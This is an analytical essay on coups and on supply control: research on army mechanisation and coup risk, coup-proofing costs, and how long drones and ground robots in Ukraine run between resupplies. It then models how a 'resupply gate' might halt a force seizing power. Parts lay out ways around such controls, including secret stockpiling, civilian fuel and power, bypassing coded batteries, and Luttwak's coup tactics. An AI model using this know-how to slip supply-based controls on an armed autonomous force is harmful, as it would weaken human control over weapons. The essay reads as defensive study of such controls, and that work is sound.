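*How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) found that countries whose armies have fewer armoured vehicles per soldier see more coup attempts, which is evidence against the idea that weak armies are safer. The study measured mechanisation as the number of armoured vehicles per 100 ground combat soldiers and compared it with coup attempts around the world from 1979 to 2019. The data cover 6,153 country-years (one country in one year), 155 of which had at least one attempt.

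A country with no armoured vehicles had a 3.5 per cent chance of a coup attempt in a given year, according to the version of the analysis that runs to 2014 and controls for wealth, regime type, military spending and conflict. The chance was 1.8 per cent for a country with about three vehicles per 100 soldiers, a level that roughly a quarter of the sample exceeded. It was a further 1.2 percentage points lower at the highest level of mechanisation. The number of vehicles made no difference to whether an attempt succeeded.

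Choulis and colleagues attribute this to the danger of a failed coup. Plotters have to work in secret, so they can't be sure who will join them. If they misjudge their support in an army with many tanks, they may start an armoured battle in their own capital. Tank units also tend to be based outside cities, where they have room to train, so they have to drive in along roads that loyal troops or civilians can block. And because senior officers know roughly how many vehicles each unit has, a weak faction can't easily pretend to be strong.

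Officers may also have less reason to rebel simply because new equipment makes them content. The political scientist Samuel Huntington once advised new democracies to "give them toys". Choulis and colleagues think this is not the main reason, because the result holds when they compare countries with similar military spending. But two armies can spend the same amount and not be equally happy with what they bought, so the test doesn't rule out contentment.

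The result comes mostly from comparing different countries, because mechanisation changes slowly within a country, and countries with many tanks may differ from the rest in ways nobody measured. A ruler who fears a coup may also buy fewer tanks. Choulis and colleagues tried to allow for this by estimating both effects together, and the result held. But mechanisation improved their forecasts very little. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the forecasts averaged 0.822 with it and 0.817 without it, and in three of ten trials they were better without it.

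This is still fairly good evidence against the simple belief that weaker armies are safer, and several earlier studies also found fewer coup attempts where armies were larger or better funded. But it is poor evidence about rationing, because a tank counts the same with or without shells. Mujib's tanks in Bangladesh would have raised his army's score even while their ammunition was stored in a depot outside the capital.

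If Choulis and colleagues are right that plotters hold back because a failed coup could mean tanks firing on tanks, it matters which side is short of ammunition. Unloading every tank would remove much of that fear, and might make a coup seem less risky. Unloading only the regular army's tanks, while the palace guard keeps its shells, would make a failed coup worse for the plotters. That is a reason to give loyal troops custody of the ammunition instead of keeping the whole army short.

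### When ammunition should matter

Ammunition should matter more in some coups than in others. Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014) compares three ways of understanding coups, as battles, as elections and as coordination games. Singh tested these against a database of coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and eight detailed cases. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a historian's review of the book, gives a critical account of the results.

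Singh found that coups are poorly explained as battles won by the stronger side, because both sides want to rule the country intact. They are therefore reluctant to use much force, and the losers usually flee or surrender before they run out of supplies. Ammunition would matter in a coup decided by battle, but only the ammunition each side had where the fighting took place.

A coup can be seen as an election among officers, in which each commander backs the side he prefers. In that case, a shortage of ammunition doesn't stop officers from choosing a side, and those who resent it may choose the plotters. Singh rejected the election view too, because most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took.

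Singh sees a coup as a coordination game, in which officers join the side they expect most others to join. In the 1991 Soviet coup attempt, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side convinced people that the army was deserting the plotters. The plotters then called off their attack on the parliament because they doubted that the troops would obey.

In a coordination game, a shortage of ammunition can matter only if people know about it. The majors in Dhaka understood that a tank looks the same with or without shells. A ruler who wanted his locked depots to deter a coup would therefore have to tell his officers how little the regular units could fire. Foreign enemies would probably also hear about it, so a ruler with dangerous neighbours has a strong reason to keep the shortage secret.

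Singh also found that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by junior officers, because generals can more easily persuade everyone that the outcome is settled. Generals are also more likely to have the authority to open a depot. A rule that only senior commanders can release ammunition might therefore hinder a plot by junior officers but do little to stop one by generals.

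Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana and that the data leave out everything before 1950, and also cites two failed coups as evidence against the theory. In Tokyo in February 1936, more than a thousand soldiers occupied the centre of the city, with the sympathy of some generals, until the emperor ordered the army to put them down. His order carried authority because officers considered him divine, and Singh's theory plays down such beliefs. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a television station, as Singh would have advised, but President Erdogan reached the public through a mobile phone. These cases weaken Singh's claims about ideology and broadcasting, but they don't support the view of coups as battles, since supplies decided neither outcome.

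Control of supplies should matter most in standoffs that last days or weeks, like the one in Damascus in 1984. Singh's theory suggests that such standoffs are uncommon, because most officers join the likely winner early.

### What protection against coups costs

Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, describes how rulers who fear coups promote loyal officers over good ones, centralise command and stop units from sharing information. They also restrict training, sometimes by banning live-fire exercises or limiting how many units can practise together near the capital. Plotters can use an exercise as an excuse to move armed men into position, so these limits make sense as protection. But troops who never practise with live ammunition or alongside other units will probably fight badly.

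Quinlivan counted technical expertise among the five elements of coup-proofing because skilled officers appreciate the risks of a coup. Talmadge disagrees, arguing that rulers who fear coups try to prevent expertise more often than they encourage it, because it makes officers more dangerous. Both could be right about different armies. Expertise may make an officer less willing to attempt a coup but better at carrying one out, and a ruler has to guess which effect matters more.

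Talmadge's main example is South Vietnam. In the first half of 1969, 66 per cent of its manoeuvre battalions, the units that do most of the ground fighting, held no training, and only 4 per cent trained for a month or more. The country had the means to train, since its American allies made training a high priority. Its presidents had good reason to fear their officers, who had killed an earlier president in a coup in 1963. Still, the figures don't prove that fear of coups stopped the training. American advisers reported that many commanders weren't interested in it, and some battalions were busy fighting.

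The 1st Division, based near the border with North Vietnam and far from the capital, adopted much better practices. Talmadge expects this, because a distant unit is of little use in a coup and faces the enemy first. A ruler who rations ammunition could likewise preserve some of the army's fighting strength by supplying distant units more freely, as Morocco presumably did during the war in Western Sahara.

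McMahon and Slantchev's model can explain why South Vietnam's generals were disloyal even though the country faced a dangerous enemy, which should have made them loyal. The generals could expect the Americans to do much of the fighting whoever governed in Saigon. In the model's terms, they therefore faced a weaker enemy than if they had fought alone, and had less reason to stay loyal.

#### Rebellion and civil war

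An army too weak for a coup may also be too weak to stop rebels. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, studied 49 African states from 1970 to 2000. He measured coup-proofing by the number of ground forces able to resist a coup, such as armies, presidential guards and gendarmeries. In a given year, a typical state with one such force had a 1.1 per cent chance of a new civil conflict with at least 25 battle deaths. With four, the chance was 5.9 per cent.

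Powell gives several reasons for this. Rival forces coordinate badly, purged soldiers may join the rebels, and equipment goes to loyal units instead of the regular army. In Sierra Leone, President Siaka Stevens gave his Internal Security Unit modern weapons and Cuban advisers, and eventually disarmed the army. He held power for seventeen years. The country fell into civil war in the 1990s, after he left office, so his treatment of the army was at most one cause among several.

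Powell qualified this result in a later study, *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict* (2017), which used data on 107 authoritarian states from 1971 to 2011. He found that coup-proofing was associated with more civil conflict only where the risk of a coup was high. For a state with a score of 3 on a similar count of forces, the yearly chance of a new conflict rose from 1.5 per cent to 2.7 per cent when the estimated risk of a coup reached 10 per cent, and to 5.8 per cent when it reached 20 per cent. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Powell used a lenient, one-tailed test of significance, and only two of the six versions of his analysis would pass the usual two-tailed test at the 5 per cent level.

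His explanation is that a frightened ruler won't send his best troops away from the capital. In the summer of 2014, Islamic State fighters were overrunning northern Iraq, and by some reports up to 30,000 regular soldiers fled from about 800 of them. Prime Minister Nuri al-Maliki had a well-armed special operations force under his own control. But in August, amid rumours of a coup, he deployed elite troops around Baghdad.

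Rationing could have the same effect. If a ruler locks up the army's ammunition because he fears a coup, he will be slowest to release it when rebels are gaining ground and his officers are angry about the losses. In Mali in early 2012, soldiers complained that President Amadou Toumani Touré wasn't giving them the means to fight a rebellion in the north. Touré denied it. In March a mutiny over the war turned into a coup that removed him. It isn't clear that he was rationing supplies out of fear, but his soldiers' belief that he was holding them back helped cause the coup.

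### The missing data

None of these studies measures who controls an army's ammunition or fuel. Choulis and colleagues count vehicles, and note that there are no data on how armies distribute them among units. Powell counts armed organisations. Spending figures don't help much either, because they usually combine wages with equipment. Any conclusion about rationing therefore has to be inferred from studies of something else.

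Data on control of ammunition would be hard to collect. Powell considers statistical work on military purges nearly impossible, because rulers and commanders hide who serves in their armies. Milton Obote, as president of Uganda, complained that even he didn't know the size of the army Idi Amin commanded. Ammunition is probably even harder to study, since researchers would need to know what each unit near the capital held, who had the keys, and when either changed.

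Researchers would also have to compare rulers who rationed supplies with rulers in similar danger who didn't. McMahon argues that rulers restrict an army's resources mainly when they can't fill it with people who benefit from their rule, so rationing would be most common where officers are least loyal.

Even perfect records might not show whether rationing works, because coups are rare. Suppose rationing cut the yearly chance of an attempt from 3.5 to 1.8 per cent, about as much as the armoured vehicles appeared to. Researchers would need about 1,400 country-years with rationing, and as many without it, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, according to the standard formula for comparing two proportions. Reaching 1,400 would take 35 countries rationing for 40 years each. Morocco's restrictions, which seem to have lasted about 28 years, would supply 2 per cent of the country-years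 needed with rationing.

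## How long autonomous machines run and who resupplies them

There are no reports of coup plotters using a force of autonomous weapons, so there are no past cases from which to judge how long one would last without supplies. But engineers can measure how long a machine runs, and the war in Ukraine has tested thousands of them. People still steer most of these machines, so their running times describe the hardware better than they describe an autonomous force. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, quotes a robotics executive's estimate that no more than 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous.

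### How long each kind of machine runs

Small battery drones have to come back soonest. The Chinese company DJI gives its Mavic 4 Pro, a camera drone from 2025, a maximum of 51 minutes in the air, which users will rarely get in wind or cold. A bigger battery helps less than one might expect, because the drone has to lift it. The least power that a drone needs to hover is

$$P = \sqrt{\frac{W^3}{2\rho A}}$$

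where $W$ is its weight, $\rho$ is the density of the air and $A$ is the area its rotors sweep. Suppose a drone weighs 2 kilograms without its battery and carries a battery of 1 kilogram. A 4-kilogram battery would hold four times the energy, but it would double the total weight, so hovering would take 2.8 times the power. The drone would stay up only about 40 per cent longer.

Long-range attack drones fly one way, so resupplying a force that uses them means delivering new drones. In October 2025, Ukrainian drones struck an oil refinery at Tyumen in Siberia, about 2,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

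Large surveillance aircraft burn fuel and stay up much longer. General Atomics claims its American MQ-9A Reaper can fly for up to 27 hours, though it flies for less time when carrying missiles. The solar-powered Zephyr flew for 67 days in a test in early 2025, recharging its batteries every day. It weighs about 75 kilograms, so it can lift a camera or a radio relay but no useful weapon.

#### On the ground

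The best evidence on armed ground robots comes from a road junction in Ukraine in the summer of 2025. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) describes how a single tracked robot, the Droid TW 12.7, held the junction for 45 days with a heavy machine gun. Its operator sat about 10 kilometres away, and no soldier stayed at the position.

The robot still depended on people. According to Charter 97's *The AFU Combat Robot Held Its Own Position For 45 Days* (2026), a summary of Business Insider's interview with the unit's commander, a crew serviced the robot every two days. That makes about 22 services over the operation. Each took around four hours at first, and two hours after the unit bought extra batteries.

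It isn't clear whether the robot would have run out of energy or ammunition first. TechRadar's *'Not 300 but almost'* reports that it got fresh batteries and ammunition at the same two-day service. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* gives its load as 300 rounds. A Browning of this type fires roughly 450 to 600 rounds a minute, so firing continuously, it could have used all 300 in well under a minute. The army spokesperson in Washington Technology's article complained that there was never enough charge or ammunition.

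Robots that carry supplies move more and need recharging sooner. A Ukrainian soldier quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* said that one Termit robot made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours moving, or about five hours a trip. In 24 Канал's *Болото, оптоволокно и еще 70 тысяч на доработки*, a report from a Ukrainian repair workshop, mechanics said they had tested a manufacturer's new battery that lasted 11 kilometres, while their missions averaged about 20. One estimated that frost cuts range by about 30 per cent, which would reduce that battery's range to less than 8 kilometres.

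Walking robots do worse. Boston Dynamics gives its four-legged Spot, an unarmed inspection robot, about 90 minutes of normal use.

#### At sea

Crewless ships can carry far more fuel for their size. The defence company Leidos said its Sea Hunter had sailed more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously from Hawaii to San Diego (Seapower Magazine, 2026). In June 2026 a smaller British vessel, Pioneer, spent over 100 hours off Plymouth without anyone touching it, although operators ashore controlled it throughout (MarineLink, *ACUA Ocean USV Collects 100 Hours of Continuous Multi-Domain Data*, 2026).

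The longest endurance figures for autonomous submarines are manufacturers' claims. Boeing gives a range of 6,500 nautical miles for Echo Voyager, the forerunner of the U.S. Navy's Orca. Covering that distance at 3 knots would take about 90 days, but the submarine has to come near the surface every few days to recharge its batteries from a diesel generator.

| Machine | Resupply interval | What runs out first | Kind of evidence |
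|---|---|---|---|
| Small battery drone (Mavic 4 Pro) | Up to 51 minutes | Battery charge | Maker's claim, 2025 |
| Long-range one-way drone | One flight of about 2,000 km | The aircraft itself | Service, 2025 |
| Large surveillance aircraft (MQ-9A) | Up to 27 hours | Fuel | Maker's claim |
| Solar aircraft (Zephyr) | 67 days | Probably the batteries, through ageing | Test, 2025 |
| Armed ground robot on guard (Droid TW 12.7) | 2 days | Battery charge or ammunition | Service, 2025 |
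| Ground robot carrying supplies | 11 km on a new battery | Battery charge | Test by a Ukrainian unit, reported in 2026 |
| Walking robot (Spot) | About 90 minutes | Battery charge | Maker's claim |
| Crewless ship (Defiant) | 5 days shown; 90 days to a year intended | Fuel or a failed part | Test, 2025; design goals |
| Crewless submarine (Echo Voyager) | 6,500 nautical miles | Fuel | Maker's claim |

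The machines that run longest are the least useful for holding a capital. A submarine can't guard a television station, and a solar aircraft can watch a crowd but can't block a street. The machines that could do those jobs need refueling or recharging after anywhere from an hour to a few days.

### Why a machine on guard needs recharging

A rifle on a shelf uses nothing, but a robot watching a road runs its cameras, computer and radio all the time. It may also have to warm its battery in winter. A satellite terminal of the kind that many Ukrainian robots carry draws somewhere between 25 and 100 watts, depending on the model. The time a battery lasts is

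$$t = \frac{E}{P_s + d\,P_m}$$

where $E$ is the stored energy, $P_s$ is the power the robot uses standing still, $P_m$ is the extra power it uses to move and $d$ is the share of the time it spends moving. Suppose a robot has a 5-kilowatt-hour battery, uses 100 watts standing still and needs another 1,500 watts to drive. If it never moves, it lasts 50 hours. If it drives for 12 per cent of the time, about as much as that Termit did, it lasts 18 hours, and with constant driving it lasts about three.

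A legged robot uses more power standing still than one on wheels or tracks, because its motors have to hold its body up. By Boston Dynamics' figures, Spot's battery lasts about three hours on standby, only twice as long as in normal use. A drone can save power by landing. Both sides in Ukraine have placed small drones beside roads to wait in ambush, where a battery that would last less than an hour in flight can last several hours.

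A robot saves the most energy by turning almost everything off. *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'* (Indyukhova, 2026) quotes a commander as saying that batteries can keep an armed robot on standby for a long period. A robot that sleeps until a low-power sensor wakes it might use a few watts, and at 5 watts the battery in the example would last about six weeks. But a sleeping robot can't patrol or scan faces at a checkpoint. Plotters could use standby to hide machines near a palace before a coup, but it would help them much less with controlling the streets afterwards.

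### How far machines resupply other machines

#### Carrying and loading on land

Ukraine probably has the most experience of using machines to carry supplies under fire. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 missions in August 2026. Most of this work is haulage. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, according to Bidochko, about 19 of every 20 ground-robot tasks are logistics or evacuation, and monthly deliveries rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later. Heavy drones bring almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most exposed positions. Machines can also deliver armed machines. In July 2026 a crewless boat carried a ground robot with a machine gun to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot rolled ashore and attacked.

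People still load and steer most of these machines. On the night Indyukhova visited a Ukrainian unit, soldiers hurriedly loaded robots by hand while enemy drones circled about 5 kilometres away. An operator 40 kilometres away then drove the first robot, while another crew flew a reconnaissance drone above it. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that remote control saves operators' lives but doesn't drastically reduce the number of people needed.

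The American company Aurora began hauling commercial freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, but soon put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request. A driverless truck replaces only the driver, since workers still load the trailer, fill the tank and inspect the brakes.

#### Charging stations and battery changes

Recharging is much easier to automate. DJI and several other companies sell weatherproof boxes that a small drone lands on to recharge. Some boxes use a robotic arm to change the battery instead, which avoids the wait. In July 2025 the Chinese company UBTech showed a humanoid robot, the Walker S2, that changes its own battery, which the company says takes about three minutes.

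Technicians have to install these charging stations and replace worn parts, but they may not need to visit for months. Between visits, the machines can recharge without anyone approving each charge. A government that wanted recharging to require a person's consent would have to keep such stations out of the force or control their electricity supply.

#### Loading weapons

Self-loading weapons have existed for decades. The Soviet T-72 tank, from the 1970s, has a rotating magazine that feeds 22 rounds to the gun without a human loader. But soldiers have to refill the magazine by hand, so the machinery only delays the need for people. Large missiles are even harder to load. When an empty missile canister was loaded into a launcher on the cruiser USS Chosin at sea in October 2024, American sailors did the work throughout, using a special device.

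According to Bidochko, the Kyiv School of Economics Institute lists automated loading and unloading among the near-term priorities for military robots. There doesn't seem to be a deep technical obstacle. Factories use robots to move heavy parts of standard sizes, and an army could pack its ammunition in boxes that a robot can grip. Soldiers load by hand today partly because the loads vary, the robots come from many makers, and soldiers are already there. It would be unwise to plan on people being needed for this work for long.

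#### Refuelling in the air

An experimental American drone, the X-47B, took fuel from a crewed tanker in 2015. In 2021 a prototype of the MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker, passed fuel to crewed fighters. Combining these abilities would let one uncrewed aircraft refuel another in flight, as the Turkish plotters' crewed tankers refuelled other aircraft in 2016. But the MQ-25 still has landing trials ahead, and the first production deliveries are expected in 2029, according to Shephard's *US Navy’s MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests*. Even then, people on a ship or at an airfield will have to fill the tanker.

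#### Refuelling and repair at sea

On 11 September 2026 the destroyer USS Chafee refuelled Seahawk, one of the U.S. Navy's crewless vessels. People had to board Seahawk to do it, according to *US destroyer practices at-sea drone refueling* (Barrett, 2026). The work is dangerous because sailors have to board a moving vessel and handle lines and a heavy hose.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is trying to remove those people through its No Manning Required Ship programme, or NOMARS. The programme's vessel, Defiant, is 180 feet long and has no room for a crew. DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo* describes a test in September 2025 in which another vessel passed a line to Defiant, with nobody aboard, then connected a refuelling probe and pumped water through it in place of fuel. The design still relies on a crew aboard the refuelling vessel, who could refuse to help.

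Defiant also has to go without repairs. DARPA's design goal is up to a year at sea without human intervention. *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026), a press release from the ship's electrical supplier Arc in Seapower Magazine, gives a figure of up to 90 days. The longest passage DARPA describes covered just over 1,100 nautical miles in five days. The ship sailed another 1,000 miles that month, then spent the winter in Long Beach while engineers changed several systems to make it more reliable.

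A ship with no mechanic has to isolate a fault and keep running on whatever still works. In November 2026, Arc was still developing and integrating a power system that monitors its own condition, recovers from some failures, and lets operators start it remotely, a job that used to require a technician on board. Five days of successful running is weak evidence that a ship can run for 90 days, let alone a year, because many faults appear only after weeks of vibration and salt water.

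If the programme succeeds, repairs will also become harder to deny. Defiant's hull is simple enough for the ship to be maintained in nearly any port, or at any small shipyard that normally works on yachts and tugs, and a navy can't watch all of those places the way it can watch its own dockyards.

### Losses, repairs and replacements in Ukraine

The Royal United Services Institute, a London research organisation, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Many of these are cheap attack drones that nobody expects to recover, so a front-line unit uses them up much as it does shells.

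How long ground robots last varies widely. A mechanic in a workshop described by 24 Канал said that a unit might lose one robot within ten minutes and use another for months. His unit's first Termits worked from November until the end of March. Bidochko quotes the head of the robot maker Tencore as saying in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day, which would be 730 to about 1,800 a year. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War* reports that Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 ground robots in 2025, up from 2,000 the year before. At that brigade's rate of loss, all 15,000 would have supplied only 8 to 20 brigades, and Ukraine has many more than that. The brigade was probably fighting in an unusually bad place or during a bad period.

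Counts of enemy losses are even less certain. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) also reports the Ukrainian General Staff's tally of 3,213 since 2022. Part of the gap may come from different definitions, because a robot that is hit may be repairable. Indyukhova watched a drone set fire to the cargo of a supply robot that had already survived two hits. The robot's commander still thought his mechanics could probably repair it.

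Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, describes a Ukrainian robot attack that Russian drones defeated, but argues that the defeat won't matter much because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. Since factories can make up for heavy losses, limiting a force like this through resupply would require controlling deliveries of new machines as well as batteries and shells.

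A force that had seized a capital would probably lose machines much more slowly than Ukraine does, because it wouldn't face thousands of attack drones. Ukraine's losses are therefore a poor guide to how soon such a force would need replacements. Mechanical wear in Ukraine is more relevant, though city streets are easier on a robot than mud and craters.

#### Workshops near the front

Ukrainian brigades put repair workshops of ten to twelve people inside their drone and robot battalions, according to a Modern War Institute article. The workshops make some parts and repair many machines within hours. American bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan had to ship broken robots back to manufacturers in Massachusetts. The article also describes a Lithuanian repair vehicle, costing about $36,000, that carries two technicians, a 3D printer and welding equipment and can work for two days without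 outside support.

24 Канал reports that mechanics wait many weeks for some manufacturers' service and sometimes strip two or even three damaged robots to repair another. At that rate, thirty broken robots would yield seven to ten working ones. Iran similarly cannibalized aircraft to keep its F-14s flying. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* also lists shortages of spare parts and dozens of different models among the problems Ukrainian forces have yet to solve. Fast repair near the front therefore depends on a stock of parts or wrecks.

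Keeping robots running also takes a lot of people. The chief engineer of a ground-robot battalion told LB.ua, in the interview *Андрій Фокусник Фонта головний інженер батальйону НРК* (2026), that keeping a single robot working takes thirty people. He was presumably counting everyone who contributes, many of whom also look after other machines, because thirty people working only on each robot would have meant 450,000 people for Ukraine's 15,000 new robots. Even if each person looked after ten robots, a force of 1,000 robots would need 3,000 people.

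People also have to retrieve stuck robots. In *Все удивлялись, как нам это удалось*, Шляхтин and Бельзецкая interviewed a soldier whose job is to recover ground robots, some of them from rivers and rubble. Machines are starting to take over part of this work. Vivdych (2026), in *A Ukrainian ground robot hauls up to 500 kg*, reports that a Ukrainian company says its LOKO robot can tow broken robots back for repair. A mechanic still has to diagnose a burnt-out motor and replace it.

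Mechanics used to work in a distant depot or factory that the fighting unit didn't control. In Ukraine they now belong to the same battalion as the robots. That makes military sense, but if the battalion joined a coup, its mechanics might join too, and an outsider could withhold only the parts the battalion hadn't yet received.

### Supplies that civilians also use

Electricity is the easiest supply to replace. The 5-kilowatt-hour battery in the example holds about as much energy as a European household uses in half a day. An ordinary wall socket could charge it in two or three hours, so a unit that lost its military charging station could recharge in an office building. A government could cut the power to a district, but homes and hospitals would lose power too, and the unit could still recharge from a small petrol generator.

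Petrol and diesel are nearly as easy to find, at filling stations and harbours. Larger drones can be a little harder to fuel. The Reaper, for example, needs jet fuel and a runway, though civilian airports have both.

Many parts also come from ordinary shops and suppliers. The Ukrainian workshop adds cameras, an onboard computer, a controller and a satellite terminal to a new robot for 60,000 to 70,000 hryvnias, roughly $1,500. Anyone can buy the terminal, but it works only while the satellite company provides service. Most cities have plenty of commercial motors and battery cells, but a long war would use up local stocks, and China makes a large share of the world's supply.

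Other supplies have no good civilian substitute:

- **Military explosives** come from a few specialised plants. The United States stopped making TNT in 1986 and ordered a new plant in Kentucky only in November 2024. Mining explosives can replace some of them in a crude bomb, but not in an artillery shell or a guided missile.
- **Special batteries** power many missiles. A thermal battery stays inert for years until a charge melts the salts inside it, then delivers a lot of power once. A phone or car battery can't do that job in the same space.
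- **Seekers**, the sensors that guide a missile to its target, often need cooled infrared detectors that few companies make. Cheap attack drones avoid the problem by using ordinary video cameras.
- **Certain engine parts**, such as the turbine blades of small jet engines for cruise missiles, also come from few makers. The Reaper is easier to keep flying, because its engine belongs to a family that civilian aircraft also use.

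Even a supply without a ready substitute may not stay scarce. In October 2020 Canada suspended exports of the targeting cameras for Turkey's TB2 armed drone, and Rotax, the Austrian maker of the drone's engine, stopped deliveries too. Turkey switched to cameras and engines made by its own industry and kept building the drone. But Turkey had a large defence industry and was not cut off from the world, whereas plotters would have neither the factories nor the years needed to develop substitutes.

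Civilian access to bullets varies by country. Most governments keep heavy machine-gun ammunition away from civilians, but people can legally buy it in many parts of the United States. A robot with a rifle would be easier to supply there than in Japan.

Armed robots are awkward to control through their supplies because they usually run out of energy first, and energy is what plotters can replace most easily. Ammunition and explosives are much harder to replace, but a force that mostly stands guard may hardly use them. An unloaded robot can still film a crowd or frighten people, as the tanks in Dhaka did.

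A manufacturer could make robots harder to resupply with energy by building them to accept only coded batteries. That would stop someone with an extension lead and no technical help, but probably would not stop a workshop like the one in Ukraine for long, since its mechanics already fit extra batteries and sometimes replace a robot's control electronics.

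## How stocks, time and seized depots decide whether a gate works

Whether a resupply gate works depends on how long the force can keep going after the gate closes and how long it needs to take power. Mechanics who need a week to bypass a coded battery can't help plotters who want to take the capital by morning, but they could keep a junta's robots running for years.

### Working out the time to halt

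The time to halt is the usable stock divided by the rate of use:

$$T = \frac{S + K + V}{r}$$

Here $S$ is the forward stock when the gate closes, $K$ is what the force captures afterwards, $V$ is what it gets from civilian sources and $r$ is how much it uses per day. A column of vehicles that has 20,000 litres of fuel and burns 10,000 a day stops after two days. If it captures a tanker truck with 5,000 litres, it can run for another half day.

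Civilian sources usually provide a steady flow, not a single delivery. If they supply $v$ per day, then $V$ equals $vT$, and the formula becomes

$$T = \frac{S + K}{r - v}$$

With the captured tanker and 2,000 litres a day from filling stations, the column lasts about three days. With 6,000 a day it lasts just over six, and with 10,000 it never has to stop. A small leak barely weakens the gate, but one as large as the force's daily use defeats it.

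The gate stops a seizure of power only if

$$d + T < D$$

where $d$ is the time it takes to notice the plot and close the gate, and $D$ is the time the seizure needs. If the plotters need 13 hours and the government takes five to close the gate, the force has to run out within the remaining eight. The column would have to be down to about 3,300 litres when the gate closed, a sixth of what it started with, and find no fuel on the way.

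Plotters can also build up their forward stock by filling every tank on the eve of the coup or by saving a little at a time. A battalion that receives 20,000 rounds a month for training and secretly keeps 5 per cent of them will have 12,000 after a year. The only defence is to count what units hold, which even honest units find difficult.

#### Noticing and closing

The delay $d$ may be long because plotters try to lengthen it. Luttwak (2016), in *Coup d'État*, a handbook written from the plotters' point of view, assumes that the security agencies will notice a large or armoured team as soon as it enters the capital. The plotters therefore take the telephone exchanges, switch off mobile-phone relays and occupy the main junctions. Officials then have to send messengers, some of whom don't arrive. An order to close a depot would also have to go by messenger.

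The government also has to work out what is happening. Luttwak points out that the first reports of a coup could equally mean a mutiny, an insurrection or the start of a foreign invasion. In an invasion, the custodian should open the stores. Closing them at the first report may therefore disarm an army under attack, but waiting for certainty gives any plotters hours of extra supply.

A gate that stays shut unless someone approves each issue of supplies avoids the closing delay, because no one has to send an order to stop supply. But an enemy who cuts communications would then stop resupply to the whole army.

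### Why a lack of repairs works slowly

A fleet without repairs shrinks gradually. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the working machines fails each day, the number still working after $t$ days is

$$N(t) = N_0\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $N_0$ is the number at the start. The time until only $M$ are left is

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{N_0}{M}$$

If a force has 1,000 robots, needs 600 and loses 1 per cent of the working ones each day, it falls to 600 after 51 days. It loses about five in the first 13 hours.

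Cannibalising slows the decline, and how much depends on the number of wrecks it takes to repair one machine. If mechanics have to strip two wrecks to repair a third, as in some Ukrainian workshops, the fleet loses two machines for every three breakdowns and lasts 77 days instead of 51. If one wreck has enough parts for four repairs, the fleet loses only one machine for every five breakdowns and lasts 255 days.

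Stripping wrecks for parts keeps a fleet running only if different parts fail in different machines. If every machine has to replace the same part after 100 hours of running, the wrecks contain no good copies of it, and the whole fleet stops within 100 hours.

Specialists, like parts, can be a bottleneck. In Luttwak's example, an ordinary battalion loses about 10 per cent of its effectiveness if 10 per cent of its men refuse to cooperate. But a brigade that has to fly to the capital might not arrive if even 1 per cent refused, because that 1 per cent could include the pilots or the control-tower staff. He advises plotters to recruit simple units for the coup and merely disable the complicated ones. Plotters with a choice of machines would probably do the same, so a gate that stopped an advanced fleet might just lead them to use trucks and rifles.

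### How long a seizure takes

The average coup takes about 13 hours once the plotters have launched it, according to *How to Seize a Country*, a Time article about Luttwak's book. The article doesn't explain how Luttwak measured this or whether the average includes failed coups. The book's 2016 edition lists 616 attempts from 1945 to 2010, of which 299 succeeded, and records who led each one and how it ended, but not how long it took.

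The figure does fit the advice in Luttwak's book, which tells plotters to worry only about forces that can reach the scene, usually the capital, within the 12 to 24 hours before the plotters control the government. It also fits some well-documented cases. Chun Doo-hwan's seizure of power in Seoul in 1979 took about ten hours. In Turkey in 2016, the government retook the rebels' air base about 22 hours after the coup attempt began. Park Chung Hee's 1961 coup took a little over two days to force out the prime minister, but his troops held the main government buildings by the first morning.

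The 13-hour average is a poor target for designing a gate. A few very long coups would raise the average, so more than half may have taken less time, and a gate that stopped forces at 13 hours would be too late for all of those. Plotters can also plan around their supplies, for example by choosing targets they can reach in three hours if their vehicles have fuel for six.

*Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne 2011) uses a later deadline, counting a coup as successful if the plotters seize power and hold it for at least seven days. Powell still applies that rule in the current version of the data. Other researchers count a coup as successful if the leader loses power during it, even if the new rulers soon fall. Under the seven-day rule, a gate that stopped the force on the third day could turn a success into a failure, even though the plotters had taken the capital.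 But seven days is a convention for classifying cases, so lasting that long doesn't mean a new government is secure.

After the seizure, the new rulers spend a much longer period trying to establish themselves. *Electoral Reversals*, a study of elections held after coups, argues that foreign governments may be too slow to prevent a rapid seizure of power, but that aid donors have plenty of time to influence the new regime while it consolidates. Similarly, a slow gate may not prevent the seizure but can still have time to influence the new rulers afterward.

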